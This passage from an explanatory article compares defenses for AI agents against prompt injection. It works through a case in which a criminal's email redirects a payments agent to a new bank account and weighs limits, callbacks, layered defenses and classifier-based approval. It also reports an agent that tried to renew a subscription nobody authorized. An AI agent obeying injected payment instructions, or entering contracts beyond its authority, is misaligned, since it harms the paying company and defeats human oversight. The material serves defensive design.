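| Safe Url | Which pages to open | Whether the exact address was already public | Whether to open an unverified address |
| Google's hybrid | The plan, and whether something looks suspicious | Whether to allow, block or ask | Actions in the range that requires confirmation |
| Rule of Two | How to do the task | Which of the three properties the agent has | Actions in sessions that need all three |
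| Action-selector | Which listed action fits the request | What each action does | Nothing during the task |
| Map-reduce | A restricted answer about each document | Which forms of answer are acceptable | Nothing during the task |

### A supplier's new bank details

Paying invoices is a good test of these designs because the agent has to read messages from outsiders and move money. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent might do the job. An employee notices unusual details and asks about them, while conventional software stops when an invoice doesn't fit its rules. An agent may look for a way to continue. In OpenAI's example, the agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount are permitted, but nobody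 authorized the agent to enter a new contract.

An attack raises the same problem. Suppose a company's agent pays invoices and updates supplier records, and one supplier bills $9,000 a month. A criminal emails the agent in the supplier's name, asking it to use a new bank account, and then sends a forged invoice for $60,000. If no defense stops the criminal, and the supplier notices the missing money after two monthly payments, the company has lost those payments and the $60,000, a total of $78,000.

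With skepticism alone, the agent compares the email with earlier messages and rejects it if something looks wrong, which stops clumsy forgeries. But a criminal who has taken over the supplier's email account can write from the right address and imitate earlier messages, so the whole $78,000 remains at risk. Most legitimate changes take effect immediately, although the agent will wrongly reject a few.

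A payment limit reduces the loss even if the agent believes the email. Suppose the payment system sends no more than $10,000 a month to any supplier unless an employee approves. The system holds the forged invoice, and the employee rejects it because the company never ordered anything for $60,000. The two real invoices are under the limit, so the criminal still receives $18,000. A criminal who used the full limit in both months could get $20,000. The limit also delays any legitimate invoice that brings a supplier's payments above $10,000 in a month.

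A callback to the number in the email adds almost no protection. The criminal answers the phone and confirms the new account, and the full $78,000 is at risk again. The company may be worse off than without the call, because the agent now has a record that somebody verified the account. The call also delays every legitimate change.

The fourth arrangement combines the payment limit with a phone number that the company recorded when it signed the contract. When the agent proposes a new account, software stores the details but doesn't use them. An employee calls the recorded number, reads out the new account number, and activates it only if the supplier confirms. The agent can't activate the account. It also can't edit the phone number, because a number it could edit would be no more trustworthy than the email.

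In this case the supplier denies the change and the criminal gets nothing. The callback could still fail if the criminal controls the supplier's phone line or has an accomplice at the company, but the payment limit would then cap the loss at $20,000.

| Arrangement | What it stops | Loss that remains over two months | Legitimate work it delays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skepticism alone | Emails that look wrong | Up to $78,000 | Honest changes that the agent wrongly rejects |
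| Payment limit alone | The forged $60,000 invoice | Up to $20,000 | Payments above $10,000 a month |
| Callback to the number in the email | Criminals who can't answer the call | Up to $78,000 | Every change of account |
| Callback to the protected number, plus the limit | The change of account, unless the callback fails | None, or up to $20,000 if the callback fails | Every change of account, and payments above $10,000 a month |

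The callback takes little staff time. If 30 suppliers change their accounts in a year and each call takes 15 minutes, the company spends seven and a half hours on calls. The delay may matter more, because the company can't pay a supplier that has closed its old account until an employee reaches the right person.

Whether skepticism or the limit is better alone depends on how often the criminal tries. Suppose the agent believes 5 percent of such emails. A single email then causes an expected loss of at most $3,900 (5 percent of $78,000) under skepticism alone. That is better than the limit alone, which can lose $20,000 if the agent believes every email. If a criminal makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is

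1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent,

and the expected loss under skepticism alone rises to about $50,000. The limit still holds the loss to $20,000, because it caps the total sent to the supplier however many emails the criminal writes.

The published designs handle this attack differently. Under Meta's rule, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent because it has all three properties. A Google-style policy engine could hold every change of bank details if somebody had thought to write that rule. In a version of the map-reduce pattern, a model could extract only the invoice number and amount from each invoice, and the payment software would take the account from the protected record. Safe Url would not help, because paying an invoice doesn't require opening a web address.

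### Which layer should come first?

Saboo and Dong want to enforce limits outside the model and treat its good judgment as a bonus. Willison similarly argues that the only reliable defense against data theft is to remove one part of the lethal trifecta. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that a model is a poor foundation for a guarantee because other protections can't depend on a rule it only usually obeys. By contrast, computers can mark areas of memory as data that they must never run as a program, and other protections rely on that rule always working.

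The experiments described earlier support this position. Adaptive attacks defeated most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested, while Boots's permission gateway worked even when the agent had been deceived.

But someone has to write the limits, and many tasks change as the agent learns more. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to summarize a software issue, discovers that the issue depends on another, and summarizes both. The user would probably be pleased, but a rule that allows access only to the first issue would prevent the second summary. Strict designs can therefore stop agents from finishing useful tasks, as CaMeL's low completion rate in Chen and colleagues' tests showed. Limits also don't prevent harm that stays within them, such as the two $9,000 payments.

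Díaz and colleagues propose layering both kinds of defense because each fails in a different way. The best experimental support comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that text markers and a tool restriction together let through far fewer fixed attacks than either did alone. In the invoice example, the callback can stop the $9,000 payments that the limit allows, and the limit reduces the damage if the callback fails.

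Advice to use layers can be too vague to be useful. In the same study, most second defenses added little protection. A second layer is more likely to help if it has information that the first one lacks. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of SkillFence, which uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant's misunderstandings. Similarly, the recorded phone number gives the company a fact that the email can't change.

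Anthropic has moved further toward relying on models. Its auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most approval prompts, began as a feature of Claude Code. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Substantial evidence supports this change, since auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's human testers did. OpenAI's guide for companies adds that people may switch to less controlled tools if excessive restrictions make their work difficult.

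Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but notes that it still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. Willison wants more independent evidence on prompt injection, and doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of the job. Google's tests with groups of attacking agents are another reason for caution. Even the most resistant model, running without its usual outside defenses, eventually failed in about a third of the scenarios.

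The three positions differ most over whether a model's approval can let an action proceed that would otherwise wait for a person. A mistaken suspicion delays some work in Google's hybrid, while a mistaken approval in auto mode can let a harmful command run. OpenAI's guide allows review models to flag doubtful cases but says they should never be the only protection against effects that "must not occur automatically".

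Better models should still reduce how often a person needs to check. Suppose a check costs $10 in staff time and always catches a harmful request. If *p* is the chance that a request is harmful and the model approves it anyway, and *L* is the resulting loss, the check is worth its cost when

*pL* > $10.

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the company should check any request that could cost it more than $10,000. If a better model reduces *p* to 1 in 10,000, the threshold rises to $100,000. But *p* also depends on what attackers do. A criminal who finds an email that works will send it again, which sharply raises *p* for those requests. A company that sets its threshold from the average error rate will set it too high for changes of bank details, which criminals are especially likely to target.
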